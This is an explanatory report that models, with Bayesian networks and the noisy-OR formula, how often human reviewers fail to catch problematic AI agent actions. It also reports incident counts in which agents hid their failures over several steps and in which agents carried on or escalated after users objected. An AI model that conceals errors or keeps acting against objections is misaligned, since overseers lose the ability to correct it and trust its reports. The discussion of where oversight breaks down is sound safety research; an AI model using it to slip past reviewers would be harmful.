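# Probabilistic models of failures in human oversight of AI systems

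## What an oversight failure is and how a Bayesian network represents it

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. The people doing this sometimes let a problem through because they do not notice it, misjudge it or act too late. Probabilistic models of oversight failure estimate how often that happens and which conditions make it more likely. The methods come mainly from human reliability analysis and the theory of Bayesian networks. Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often people such as plant operators and pilots make errors. Bayesian networks are diagrams for calculating the probabilities of events that depend on one another. Few published models apply either method to people who supervise AI.

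### Human oversight and its conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science meeting centre.

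The same framework has at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight addresses longer-term patterns and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the real-time layer as potentially the most consequential because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

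AI agents, which carry out tasks through many steps on their own, add to the load on that layer. Reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch an agent's errors, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Someone therefore has to assess the agent's actions while it runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

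Giving a person this job does not make the oversight effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions and hold that all four are necessary:

- Causal power: some action open to the person really changes what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives none.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to pick an action that reduces it.
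- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so dull that attention drifts.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

According to EDPS, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, failed on the last condition. Staff had the formal power to override a notice, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

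Sterz and colleagues also list factors that weaken oversight. Time pressure works against causal power and epistemic access. Exhaustion and automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself) work against epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They don't say how large these effects are. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs. A probability of failure is one way to quantify that degree.

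### The stages of a miss

A miss happens when a problem reaches the supervisor and the supervisor does not stop it. Stopping it requires four steps to succeed in order. The problem must be visible in the information the supervisor has, and the supervisor must notice it, correctly judge that it is a problem, and have and use the authority and time to stop it. These steps follow the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues give for monitoring (information must be available, and people must detect and interpret it) and for intervention (the person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible).

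Visibility fails when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents between people and agents, includes 38 cases in which an agent worked through several steps without revealing its failure and carried the error into later actions.

Overseers can miss a problem even when it is visible to them. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants could see a full, wordy list of an agent's steps but missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In a plainer case from EDPS, the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone.

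Misjudgement is harder to see from outside, because the supervisor looks busy. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants left the fault in place in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others had seen evidence of it and misread it. Time spent separated the outcomes better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

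An overseer can lack authority or time for reasons that have little to do with attention. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal right to override it. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers from using that right. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* puts 60 of its 695 cases under "no timely intervention", including some in which agents finished a consequential action faster than anyone could react.

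Two kinds of case in that taxonomy do not meet the definition of a miss. In the first, an agent acts without pausing for approval, so the supervisor may never see the problem, and the fault lies in where the designers placed the checks. In the second, which covers 42 cases, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but did not regain control. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or escalated after the user objected. A model needs separate variables for these two kinds of case because a more attentive supervisor would not change either.

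The stages combine by multiplication. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

P(stopped | problem) = P(visible | problem) × P(noticed | visible) × P(judged correctly | noticed) × P(stopped in time | judged correctly)

Each factor applies only to problems for which the previous stage succeeded, so the stages need not be independent. Moderate failure rates at each stage combine into a higher overall failure rate. If each of the four stages succeeds 90% of the time, the supervisor stops about 66% (0.9⁴) of problems and misses 34%.

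### Which probability to model

The quantity of interest is P(miss | problem), the share of problematic actions reaching the supervisor that the supervisor fails to stop. Organisations more often have figures for harm or approvals, but neither can substitute for this share.

Harm depends on more than the supervisor. With a single supervisor and no other check, the rate of harm is

P(harm) = P(problem) × P(miss | problem) × P(harm | miss)

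A better agent lowers the first factor, and good backups lower the last. Harm can therefore fall tenfold while the supervisor still misses the same fraction of problems. The supervisor's weakness becomes apparent only when the agent gets worse or the backups fail.

The approval rate misleads in another way. *Argus* (2026), which describes an agent system whose work an AI reviewer checks, has a formula that keeps the quantities apart and holds for human reviewers too. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are sound, α the probability that the reviewer approves a sound action, and β the probability that the reviewer approves a faulty one, which is the miss probability. Then

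P(sound | approved) = αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

and the denominator is the overall approval rate. Suppose that 99% of actions are sound and the reviewer approves 98% of those. A reviewer who misses half of all problems approves 97.5% of actions, and 99.5% of what they approve is sound. A reviewer who misses one problem in twenty approves 97.1%. In 10,000 actions the careless reviewer lets 50 problems through and the careful one 5, yet their approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

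The same gap appears in real data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. The article also describes a controlled study that measured misses directly. A research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 (13.6%) blocked it, a miss rate of 86.4%. Anthropic published this result while arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also were not working on their own projects, so the figure may not apply to people protecting their own systems.

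The numbers are less extreme for older kinds of automation. In an experiment from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvre in 75.3% of trials when it was correct and in 56.6% when it was wrong. They distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones only weakly, and an overall compliance rate would not have shown this. Approval rates are conclusive only at the extreme. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output.

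P(miss | problem) leaves out false alarms and depends on the mix of problems. A supervisor who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell faulty cases from sound ones and how much evidence that person wants before objecting. A miss rate can fall because the person has become better at spotting faults or because they object on less evidence, and only the false alarm rate can distinguish the two. The miss rate is also an average over a particular mix of problems. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 8% of the hidden faults on one task and 75% on another, so a miss rate from one mix of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on a different mix.

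### Bayesian networks

A miss rate alone doesn't explain why the misses happen. A Bayesian network breaks the rate down by condition. The network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows, with a set of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from "high workload" to "skims the log" means that the probability of skimming depends directly on workload, and workload is then called a parent of skimming. No path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself.

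Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only the probability of each of its states. Suppose workload is high 30% of the time, and the supervisor skims the log with probability 0.8 under high workload and 0.2 otherwise. The overall probability of skimming is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Bayes' rule also allows inference from effect to cause. If a manager learns only that the supervisor skimmed the log, the probability that workload was high rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

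Conditional independence makes larger networks manageable. Two events are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once that variable's state is known, learning whether one event occurred does not change the probability of the other. The probability of any complete combination of states is then the product of each node's probability given its parents. Three basic patterns of arrows determine which independences hold.

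In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, as in high workload → skims the log → miss. Workload and misses are correlated, but once we know whether the supervisor skimmed the log, also knowing the workload doesn't help predict a miss. This depends on there being no direct arrow from workload to miss, an assumption that may be false. An overloaded supervisor might read the whole log and still misjudge it.

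A common cause has arrows to two effects. For example, high workload may lead the supervisor both to skim the log and to answer an alarm late. Suppose the probability of a late answer is 0.6 under high workload and 0.1 otherwise, for an overall probability of 0.25. Among occasions when the supervisor skimmed the log, the probability is 0.42. The two lapses are associated only because they share a cause, so the association disappears among occasions with equal workload. Chains and common causes imply the same independences, so telling them apart requires more than records of what happened. It requires knowledge of the workplace or an experiment that changes one variable and measures the others.

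When two causes share an effect, their arrows meet at it, as in high workload → miss ← over-trust. The pattern of dependence then reverses, because causes that are unrelated in general can become related once the outcome is known. Suppose that workload is high in 30% of cases, over-trust is independently present in 50%, and a miss occurs exactly when at least one is present. Misses then occur in 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of cases, and over-trust is present in 0.50 / 0.65 = 77% of them. If an investigator finds that workload was high, the probability of over-trust drops back to 50%, because workload already accounts for the miss. If workload was normal, over-trust is certain. Incident files contain mostly misses, so in files like these the two causes would seem to exclude each other, even though they are unrelated in daily work.

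### An invented example

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent proposes actions, such as running a command or deleting files, and a reviewer approves or blocks each one on a screen. Claude Code long worked similarly by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes prompts that appear before the agent runs a command or modifies a file, and the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most subscription plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

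In the invented example, a miss can have three causes. The evidence on screen is inadequate in 20% of cases, workload is high in 30%, and the reviewer over-trusts the agent in 50%. The cases include only actions that contain a problem and come before the reviewer. The percentages are made up, but the causes have support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* states that oversight capacity depends on reviewer workload and available evidence, and over-trust corresponds to automation bias on the list by Sterz and colleagues. The Polish advisers faced two of the causes together, since their workloads were excessive and the outputs were hard to assess.

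Each cause bears mostly on one part of the sequence from visibility to action. Poor evidence keeps the problem out of sight, high workload cuts into noticing and into the time left to act, and over-trust distorts judgement. The network leaves the stages out and has four nodes, with one arrow from each cause to "miss". There are no arrows between the causes, so the model takes them to be independent of one another. On that assumption the share of cases in each combination is a simple product:

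| Evidence inadequate | Workload high | Over-trust | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 28% |
| no | no | yes | 28% |
| no | yes | no | 12% |
| no | yes | yes | 12% |
| yes | no | no | 7% |
| yes | no | yes | 7% |
| yes | yes | no | 3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 3% |

To complete the model, someone has to supply a miss probability for each of the eight rows. The overall miss probability is then the average of these eight probabilities, weighted by the shares in the last column.

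Even a table of eight numbers is hard to fill in, because some combinations of causes are rare. In 1,000 problematic actions, all three causes coincide only about 30 times. If the reviewer missed half of those 30, the uncertainty on that row would be roughly 18 percentage points in either direction. Each additional cause doubles the number of rows. Ten causes need 1,024 rows, and a company that planted 10,000 test problems to measure them would have an average of fewer than ten per row and none for many rows. Experts could not supply the numbers either, since nobody can give 1,024 considered judgements about combinations they have mostly never seen. Modellers therefore usually use a shorter formula, the noisy-OR, which needs one number for each cause and one more for everything the model leaves out.

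## The noisy-OR model of a single supervisor

The noisy-OR formula fills in all eight rows of the reviewer's table from four numbers. Three are link probabilities, one for each cause. A link probability is the probability that a cause, when present, produces a miss by itself. The fourth is the leak probability, the probability of a miss when none of the listed causes is present.

*Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) set out the version of the noisy-OR model that later work builds on. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (Heckerman, 1993) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by I. J. Good. The model is attractive because it needs only n + 1 numbers for n yes/no causes, so ten causes take 11 instead of 1,024. According to Koller's lecture slides *Independence of Causal Influence*, models of this type cut the parameters of CPCS, a large network for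 medical diagnosis, from 133,931,430 to 8,254.

### Deriving the formula

A cause in this model does not always produce a miss. For example, an overloaded reviewer may still read every line on the screen. The model therefore places a hidden yes/no event, here called a trigger, between each cause and the miss. A trigger fires with the link probability when its cause is present and never fires otherwise. A miss occurs if at least one trigger fires. Srinivas, in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (1993), compares this to an electronic OR gate with unreliable input lines. A line that fails delivers "false" to the gate even when its cause is present. Pearl calls the probability of such a failure the inhibitor probability, which equals 1 minus the link probability.

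The probability that the reviewer stops the problem is easier to calculate first, because the reviewer stops it only when no trigger fires. In the invented example, the link probabilities are 0.40 for inadequate evidence, 0.20 for high workload and 0.30 for over-trust, and the leak probability is 0.05. In one possible case, high workload and over-trust are present but the evidence is adequate.

1. The workload trigger stays silent with probability 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.
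2. The over-trust trigger stays silent with probability 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the triggers are independent, both stay silent with probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.
3. The leak acts like one more cause that is always present. It stays silent with probability 0.95, so the reviewer stops the problem with probability 0.95 × 0.56 = 0.532.
4. The probability of a miss is 1 − 0.532 = 0.468.

The evidence is adequate here, so its trigger cannot fire and contributes nothing to the product. The same steps work for any combination of causes:

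P(miss | causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ (1 − link probability), with the product taken over the causes present

Heckerman reaches the same result without hidden events by adding the causes one at a time. With no listed cause present, the reviewer misses 5% of problems. High workload makes the reviewer miss a fifth of the remaining 95%, which raises the miss rate to 24%. Over-trust adds 30% of the remaining 76%, for a total of 46.8%, and inadequate evidence adds 40% of what is left, for a total of 68.1%. The order in which the causes are added does not affect the result. Every quantity in this version is observable. Heckerman wanted this because a blood specialist he was working with could not give probabilities for the hidden variables in a related model, but had no difficulty with questions about observable ones.

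The observed miss rate under high workload alone is 24%, although the link probability is 0.20, because some of those misses come from the leak.

### What the formula assumes

In *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (1987), Pearl assumes that a symptom appears only if at least one of the diseases that can cause it is present, and that whatever masks the symptom under one disease is independent of whatever masks it under another. For a supervisor, it helps to split these two assumptions into four premises, because each premise can fail separately.

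- A miss needs at least one listed cause or the leak. If none of the triggers fires, the reviewer stops the problem.
- Each cause acts through its own trigger, and one trigger is enough. Over-trust has the same link probability whether the workload is high or normal.
- The triggers are independent given which causes are present. Among cases with both high workload and over-trust, knowing that the workload trigger fired tells nothing about the over-trust trigger.
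- No cause protects against another. An additional cause can raise the miss probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

Medicine offers an argument for these premises. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) calls it natural to treat each cause as sufficient by itself, because diseases are typically sufficient causes of their symptoms by definition. Workload is not by definition sufficient to cause a miss, so the premise needs evidence when the model is applied to a supervisor. Nobody appears to have tested the noisy-OR on people who supervise AI systems.

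The premises could plausibly fail. A sparse screen might make the reviewer suspicious, so that inadequate evidence partly cancels the effect of over-trust. *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*, by Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker, reports that careless use of the noisy-OR can substantially worsen a network's performance when causes cancel in this way, and proposes a different formula for such cases. Lack of sleep, which the example leaves out, might make two triggers more likely on the same day, so that they are no longer independent.

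The best evidence for the formula comes from a network for root disorders of apple trees, which Henrion built from one plant pathologist's judgements in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (1987). The pathologist supplied a complete table of eight probabilities for late-season growth, which can follow a warm autumn, late pruning or late fertilising. Henrion then recalculated the table from four of those numbers. For a warm autumn and late pruning together, the pathologist's estimate was 0.90 and the formula gave 0.91. For a symptom whose full table required 18 probabilities, an extended noisy-OR needed only five, with a largest discrepancy of 0.15. These comparisons show that the formula can reproduce an expert's judgements about combinations of causes, but they do not test whether those judgements were accurate.

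### The reviewer's miss rate

With the formula, the table from the invented example has a miss probability in every row:

| Evidence inadequate | Workload high | Over-trust | Share of cases | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 28% | 5.0% |
| no | no | yes | 28% | 33.5% |
| no | yes | no | 12% | 24.0% |
| no | yes | yes | 12% | 46.8% |
| yes | no | no | 7% | 43.0% |
| yes | no | yes | 7% | 60.1% |
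| yes | yes | no | 3% | 54.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 3% | 68.1% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is 30.2%. Because the example takes the causes to occur independently, there is also a shortcut. Inadequate evidence is present in 20% of cases and triggers a miss in 40% of those, so it triggers a miss in 8% of all cases. The corresponding figures are 6% for workload and 15% for over-trust. Hence

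P(miss) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.302

Each cause adds less to the miss probability when other causes are present. High workload raises the miss probability by 19 percentage points when no other cause is present, but by only 8 when the other two causes are present. This is because the reviewer would already have missed some of the same problems due to the other causes.

Over-trust is the most damaging cause overall. Eliminating it would lower the miss rate to 17.8%, compared with 24.1% if the company always provided adequate evidence and 25.7% if it kept workload normal. Over-trust has a lower link probability than inadequate evidence, but it is present in half of all cases. These predictions assume that the arrows are causal and that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged.

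The noisy-OR does not require the causes to be independent of one another, because none of its four premises concerns how often causes occur together. Pearl's 1987 paper also states the independence of the diseases separately from the two assumptions behind the noisy-OR. The formula gives the probability of a miss for each combination of causes, and the rest of the network gives the share of cases in which each combination occurs.

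Suppose the reviewer over-trusts the agent whenever workload is high, while both causes remain as common as before. The shares change because high workload never occurs without over-trust, but the miss probabilities in the last column stay the same. The overall miss rate becomes 29.4%. At the opposite extreme, where the two causes never coincide, it is 31.0%. In this example, the dependence between these two causes hardly affects the average, but it does affect how often the reviewer faces the worst conditions.

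### From a miss back to its causes

An investigator starts with a miss and wants to know what lay behind it. Bayes' rule gives the answer. When the evidence is inadequate and nothing is known about the other causes, the miss probability is

1 − 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.545

After a miss, the probability that the evidence was inadequate is therefore 0.20 × 0.545 / 0.302, or 36%, up from 20%.

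If the investigator then learns that the reviewer over-trusted the agent, the probability of inadequate evidence falls to 29%. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. In the earlier two-cause example, the effect was complete because either cause always produced a miss. Here, over-trust produces a miss by itself only 30% of the time, so the probability of inadequate evidence stays above its original 20%. If the investigator instead learns that the reviewer did not over-trust the agent, that probability rises to 52%.

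The direction of these changes does not depend on the numbers chosen. Druzdzel and Henrion show in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (1993) that, in any noisy-OR with yes/no variables whose causes are independent beforehand, finding one cause present after a miss never makes another more likely.

Problems that the reviewer stopped are informative too, and they are easier to analyse. When no miss occurs, every trigger stayed silent, so each cause's probability can be updated separately. Learning about over-trust then changes nothing about the evidence. The three causes have these probabilities:

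| Cause | Before the outcome is known | After a miss | After a stopped problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence inadequate | 20% | 36% | 13% |
| Workload high | 30% | 40% | 26% |
| Over-trust | 50% | 70% | 41% |

A cause can be present without having contributed to the miss. The evidence was inadequate in 36% of misses, but the evidence trigger fired in only 27% of them (0.08 / 0.302). Adequate evidence would have prevented only 20% of the misses, because another trigger sometimes fired in the same case. An incident report that lists the conditions present would support only the 36% figure. Estimating the other two requires the model or an experiment.

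Two causes together can also be a more probable explanation than a single cause. Pearl's 1987 paper gives the example of a patient who has two symptoms and lacks two others. One rare disease, present in 1% of people, could have caused both symptoms. Two more common diseases, with frequencies of 10% and 20%, could each have caused a different one. The pair is almost nine times as probable as the single disease. The two explanations would be equally probable if the rare disease had a frequency of about 8%. By the same reasoning, two ordinary lapses on the same day can be a better explanation of a miss than one rare failure.

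### Variables with more than two states

Workload varies by degree, and a reviewer can stop a problem late. Srinivas generalised the noisy-OR to variables with any number of states. In his version, the state of each cause travels along its own line to a function F, which determines the outcome. The line usually delivers the true state. With some probability it fails "in" a particular state, and then it delivers that state regardless of the true one. Writing u for the true states of the causes and u′ for the delivered ones:

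P(outcome x | u) = ∑ ∏ P(u′ᵢ | uᵢ), with the sum taken over every combination u′ for which F(u′) = x

The factor P(u′ᵢ | uᵢ) is the probability that line i fails in state u′ᵢ. If the delivered state matches the true one, the factor also includes the probability that the line does not fail. The expression reduces to the ordinary noisy-OR when every variable is yes/no, F is a plain OR, and lines can fail only in the state "no". An additional input that is always on provides the leak.

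F can be any function of the delivered states. For example, Srinivas uses addition to count the open paths through a communication network with unreliable links. For the invented reviewer, addition counts the triggers that fire, with the leak treated as a trigger. No trigger fires in 69.8% of cases, exactly one in 26.5%, and two or more in 3.6%. Two or more of the listed causes are present in 45% of misses, but two or more triggers fire in only 12% of them.

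For an outcome with several grades, such as "stopped in time", "stopped late" and "never stopped", a natural choice for F is the maximum, which makes the outcome the worst result that any cause produces. Henrion had already used this rule for tissue damage with four levels, which reduced the number of probabilities from 54 to ten. He notes that the rule allows no interaction between causes. If three disorders are each sufficient for moderate damage, the combined damage is still only moderate. This assumption is doubtful for a supervisor, because two short delays can add up to an intervention that comes too late.

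The two versions also treat graded causes differently. Srinivas's special case for a yes/no outcome gives each cause one inhibitor probability, so high and extreme workload would produce misses equally often. Henrion's extension assigns a separate probability to each level of a cause, so a company that expects misses to increase steadily with workload needs that version.

### Plain OR, logistic and noisy-AND models

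A plain OR gate is a noisy-OR whose link probabilities are all 1 and whose leak probability is 0, so any cause guarantees a miss. In the invented example, at least one cause is present in 72% of cases, so a plain OR would predict a miss rate of 72% instead of 30.2%. It also could not represent an overloaded reviewer who still catches the problem.

The logistic model is a closer rival. Koller's slides present it, under the name "sigmoid", alongside the noisy-OR. It assigns a weight to each cause, adds the weights of the causes present to a baseline b, and converts the total into a probability:

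P(miss) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + sum of weights))

A cause in the logistic model multiplies the odds of a miss, while a cause in the noisy-OR multiplies the probability that the reviewer stops the problem. Both models need four numbers for three causes, and both can match the invented reviewer exactly when no cause or only one is present. They then disagree about every combination:

| Causes present | Noisy-OR | Logistic |
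|---|---|---|
| Workload and over-trust | 46.8% | 75.1% |
| Evidence and workload | 54.4% | 81.9% |
| Evidence and over-trust | 60.1% | 87.8% |
| All three | 68.1% | 97.7% |

The overall miss rate is 30.2% in one model and 37.2% in the other. A company cannot tell which is right from data on causes that occur singly, so it would have to plant test problems when two or more causes are present. The logistic model can also include protective conditions such as training by giving them negative weights, whereas link probabilities cannot be negative. But link probabilities are easier to interpret for the person estimating them, who is asked how often high workload alone would make a reviewer miss a problem rather than how much it would change the log-odds of a miss.

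The choice between an OR gate and an AND gate depends on how many failures it takes for a problem to get through. OR suits a single supervisor because a failure at any one stage from visibility to action is enough for a miss. *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (Díez, 1993) concentrates on the OR gate because it appears much more often than the AND gate.

Several checks in a row follow the opposite pattern, because harm gets through only if all of them miss. Suppose a second reviewer, also with a miss rate of 30.2%, examines every action, and either reviewer can block it. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9.1% of problems. An OR gate would give 51.2%, the probability that at least one reviewer misses. Even 9.1% is too low if the two reviewers share a screen layout or a heavy workload.

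A noisy-AND also allows for a problem getting through after a check has caught it. The lecture slides *Canonical Models* derive it from the noisy-OR by reversing the states of all the variables, so that "miss" becomes "catch" and "harm" becomes "no harm". Suppose managers overrule each objection independently with probability 0.10. If both reviewers miss the problem, the action goes ahead. If one objects, it goes ahead 10% of the time, and if both object, 1%. The Polish employment offices whose managers forbade overrides had an extreme form of this weakness.

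## The leak probability for causes the model leaves out

The invented reviewer misses 5% of problems even when the evidence is adequate, the workload is normal and there is no over-trust. A phone call, a misleading file name or a gap in the reviewer's training might cause these misses. The network has no nodes for such causes, so the leak probability of 5% accounts for all of them together.

### What the leak stands for

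Henrion notes that a network, like any model, is never complete, so an effect will sometimes occur without any of its listed causes. He therefore adds a base rate, the leak probability, for "all other causes". *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) describes CPCS, the medical network mentioned earlier, in which 374 of the 448 nodes needed leak probabilities. Drawing each leak as a separate node would have almost doubled the network's size.

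A modeller who leaves out the leak assumes that the list of causes is complete. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) states that the plain noisy-OR assumes all possible causes are listed and the effect is absent whenever all of them are absent. Kaemingk (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian networks of the noisy-OR model and its generalisations*, calls this property "accountability" and considers it hard to satisfy, because listing every cause of an effect is almost impossible. For the invented reviewer, leaving out the leak would mean that the 28% of cases with no listed cause never produce a miss, and the overall miss rate would be 26.5% instead of 30.2%.

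That difference is less than four points, but the leak has a larger effect when someone investigates a miss. Suppose an investigator has ruled out high workload and over-trust. Without a leak, the model gives a probability of 100% that the evidence was inadequate, because nothing else on the list could have caused the miss. With a leak of 5%, the probability is 68%.

Unlisted causes need not be unknown. A modeller may deliberately keep only the variables that matter most or that the data can support, as *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) points out, and let the leak summarise the rest. The size of the leak therefore depends on the list. If the company removed inadequate evidence from its network, the effect of that cause would move into the leak:

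new leak = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.126

Pradhan and colleagues use this calculation to extract smaller networks from CPCS. They report a proof that the probability of the effect stays the same if the network is arranged in levels, with no arrows between nodes on the same level. Leaks of 12.6% and 5% can therefore describe the same reviewer, and it makes sense to compare two companies' leaks only if their lists of causes match.

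The leak also depends on what counts as the absence of a cause. Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, call the state in which a cause has no effect its "distinguished state". In the example, that state is normal workload, but a normal day still has busy moments. Any misses they produce are counted in the leak, so a company that defines "high workload" more strictly will find a larger leak.

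Perfect evidence, normal workload and no over-trust would together lower the miss rate from 30.2% to 5%, the leak probability. Remedies aimed at these three listed causes cannot lower it further. Incident reports can easily hide the role of unlisted causes. Out of 1,000 problems, the reviewer misses about 302, and the leak trigger fires in 50 of those. A listed cause is also present in 36 of the 50, so an investigator who stops at the first listed cause would look for an unlisted one in only the other 14.

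### Henrion's and Díez's parameters

For a cause such as high workload, some modellers use the observed miss rate of 24% and others use the link probability of 20%. Confusing the two gives wrong results.

Henrion's version, from the late 1980s, uses the 24%, which is the probability of a miss when one listed cause is present and the other listed causes are absent. This number includes the leak because unlisted causes can still operate. Díez, in *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*, defines each parameter with all other causes absent. A footnote assigns the leak to an "anonymous cause", which must therefore also be absent, so his parameter is the 20%. This report's link probabilities follow Díez's definition.

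The lecture slides *Canonical Models* call Henrion's parameters "compound" and Díez's "net". The two versions are mathematically equivalent, although they require different questions to an expert. Díez's fit the noisy-OR formula given earlier. Henrion's need a different one, in which "answer" stands for his parameter and the product runs over the causes present:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ [(1 − answer) / (1 − leak)]

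Matching the two formulas term by term gives the conversion:

link = (answer − leak) / (1 − leak)

For high workload, this is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.20.

| Only cause present | Henrion's parameter | Díez's parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Workload high | 24.0% | 20% |
| Over-trust | 33.5% | 30% |
| Evidence inadequate | 43.0% | 40% |

The conversion matters because people can observe only Henrion's numbers. Kaemingk notes that nobody building a network can separate the influence of a single cause from the spontaneous occurrence of the effect. If the company measures 0.24, 0.335 and 0.43 and enters them as link probabilities, the formula counts the leak once on its own and again in each cause's probability. With all three causes present, the predicted miss rate rises from 68.1% to 72.6%, and the overall rate rises from 30.2% to 32.9%.

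It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and enter link probabilities into a function that expects compound ones. *Model for Bayesian Network*, from the documentation of the Python library pyAgrum, lists the plain noisy-OR function as an alias for the compound version and gives the net version a separate function. The source file *multiDimNoisyORCompound.h*, from the underlying C++ library aGrUM, identifies the compound version as Henrion's. A user who gives the default function the link probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 gets 62.8% for all three causes together, because the formula removes a leak that those numbers do not include.

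Larger leaks make double counting worse. With a leak of 20% and the same link probabilities, the correct figure for all three causes is 73.1%, but double counting gives 86.2%. Switching on one cause and comparing the output with the original measurement catches both mistakes. For high workload alone, with a 5% leak, the correct model returns 24%, the double count returns 27.8%, and the opposite mistake returns 20%.

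### Where a single constant leak fails

Both formulas use the same leak probability for all cases. A modeller who uses them assumes that the unlisted causes are independent of the listed ones, equally strong in every context, and constant over time. Any of these assumptions can be false for a supervisor.

*Canonical Models* states that the noisy-OR requires the unlisted causes to be independent of the listed ones. Suppose that the company's night shifts are both busy and tiring, and that tiredness is not on the list. The leak might then be 5% under normal workload and 15% under high workload. If high workload is the only listed cause present and its true link probability is 0.20, the reviewer would miss 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32% of problems. The company knows only the 5% leak, so it would calculate a link probability of 0.28 from the 32% miss rate, attributing to workload some of the misses caused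 by tiredness. The model would then predict that hiring more people for the night shift would cut the miss rate from 32% to 5%, but the rate would fall only to 15% because the reviewers would still be tired.

A leak can also differ between kinds of work. Suppose the leak is 2% for routine file operations and 14% for changes to network settings. If three quarters of problems concern files, the average leak is 5% and the overall miss rate of 30.2% is correct, but the reviewer misses 28.0% of file problems and 36.8% of network problems. If the agent does more network work and the two kinds of problem become equally common, the average leak rises to 8% even though the reviewer has not changed. Such differences are plausible because success varied widely between tasks in the programming study described earlier, although that study did not separate a leak from other causes.

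Change over time is the hardest case, and a newly deployed AI system shows why. A reviewer learns from experience which signs usually go with a bad action. A new agent may fail in ways that produce none of those signs, or may describe a dangerous step in the same words that the old agent used for harmless ones. Evidence, workload and trust could all be as before while the reviewer misses far more. If the leak rises from 5% to 20%, the overall miss rate rises from 30.2% to 41.2%:

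P(miss) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.412

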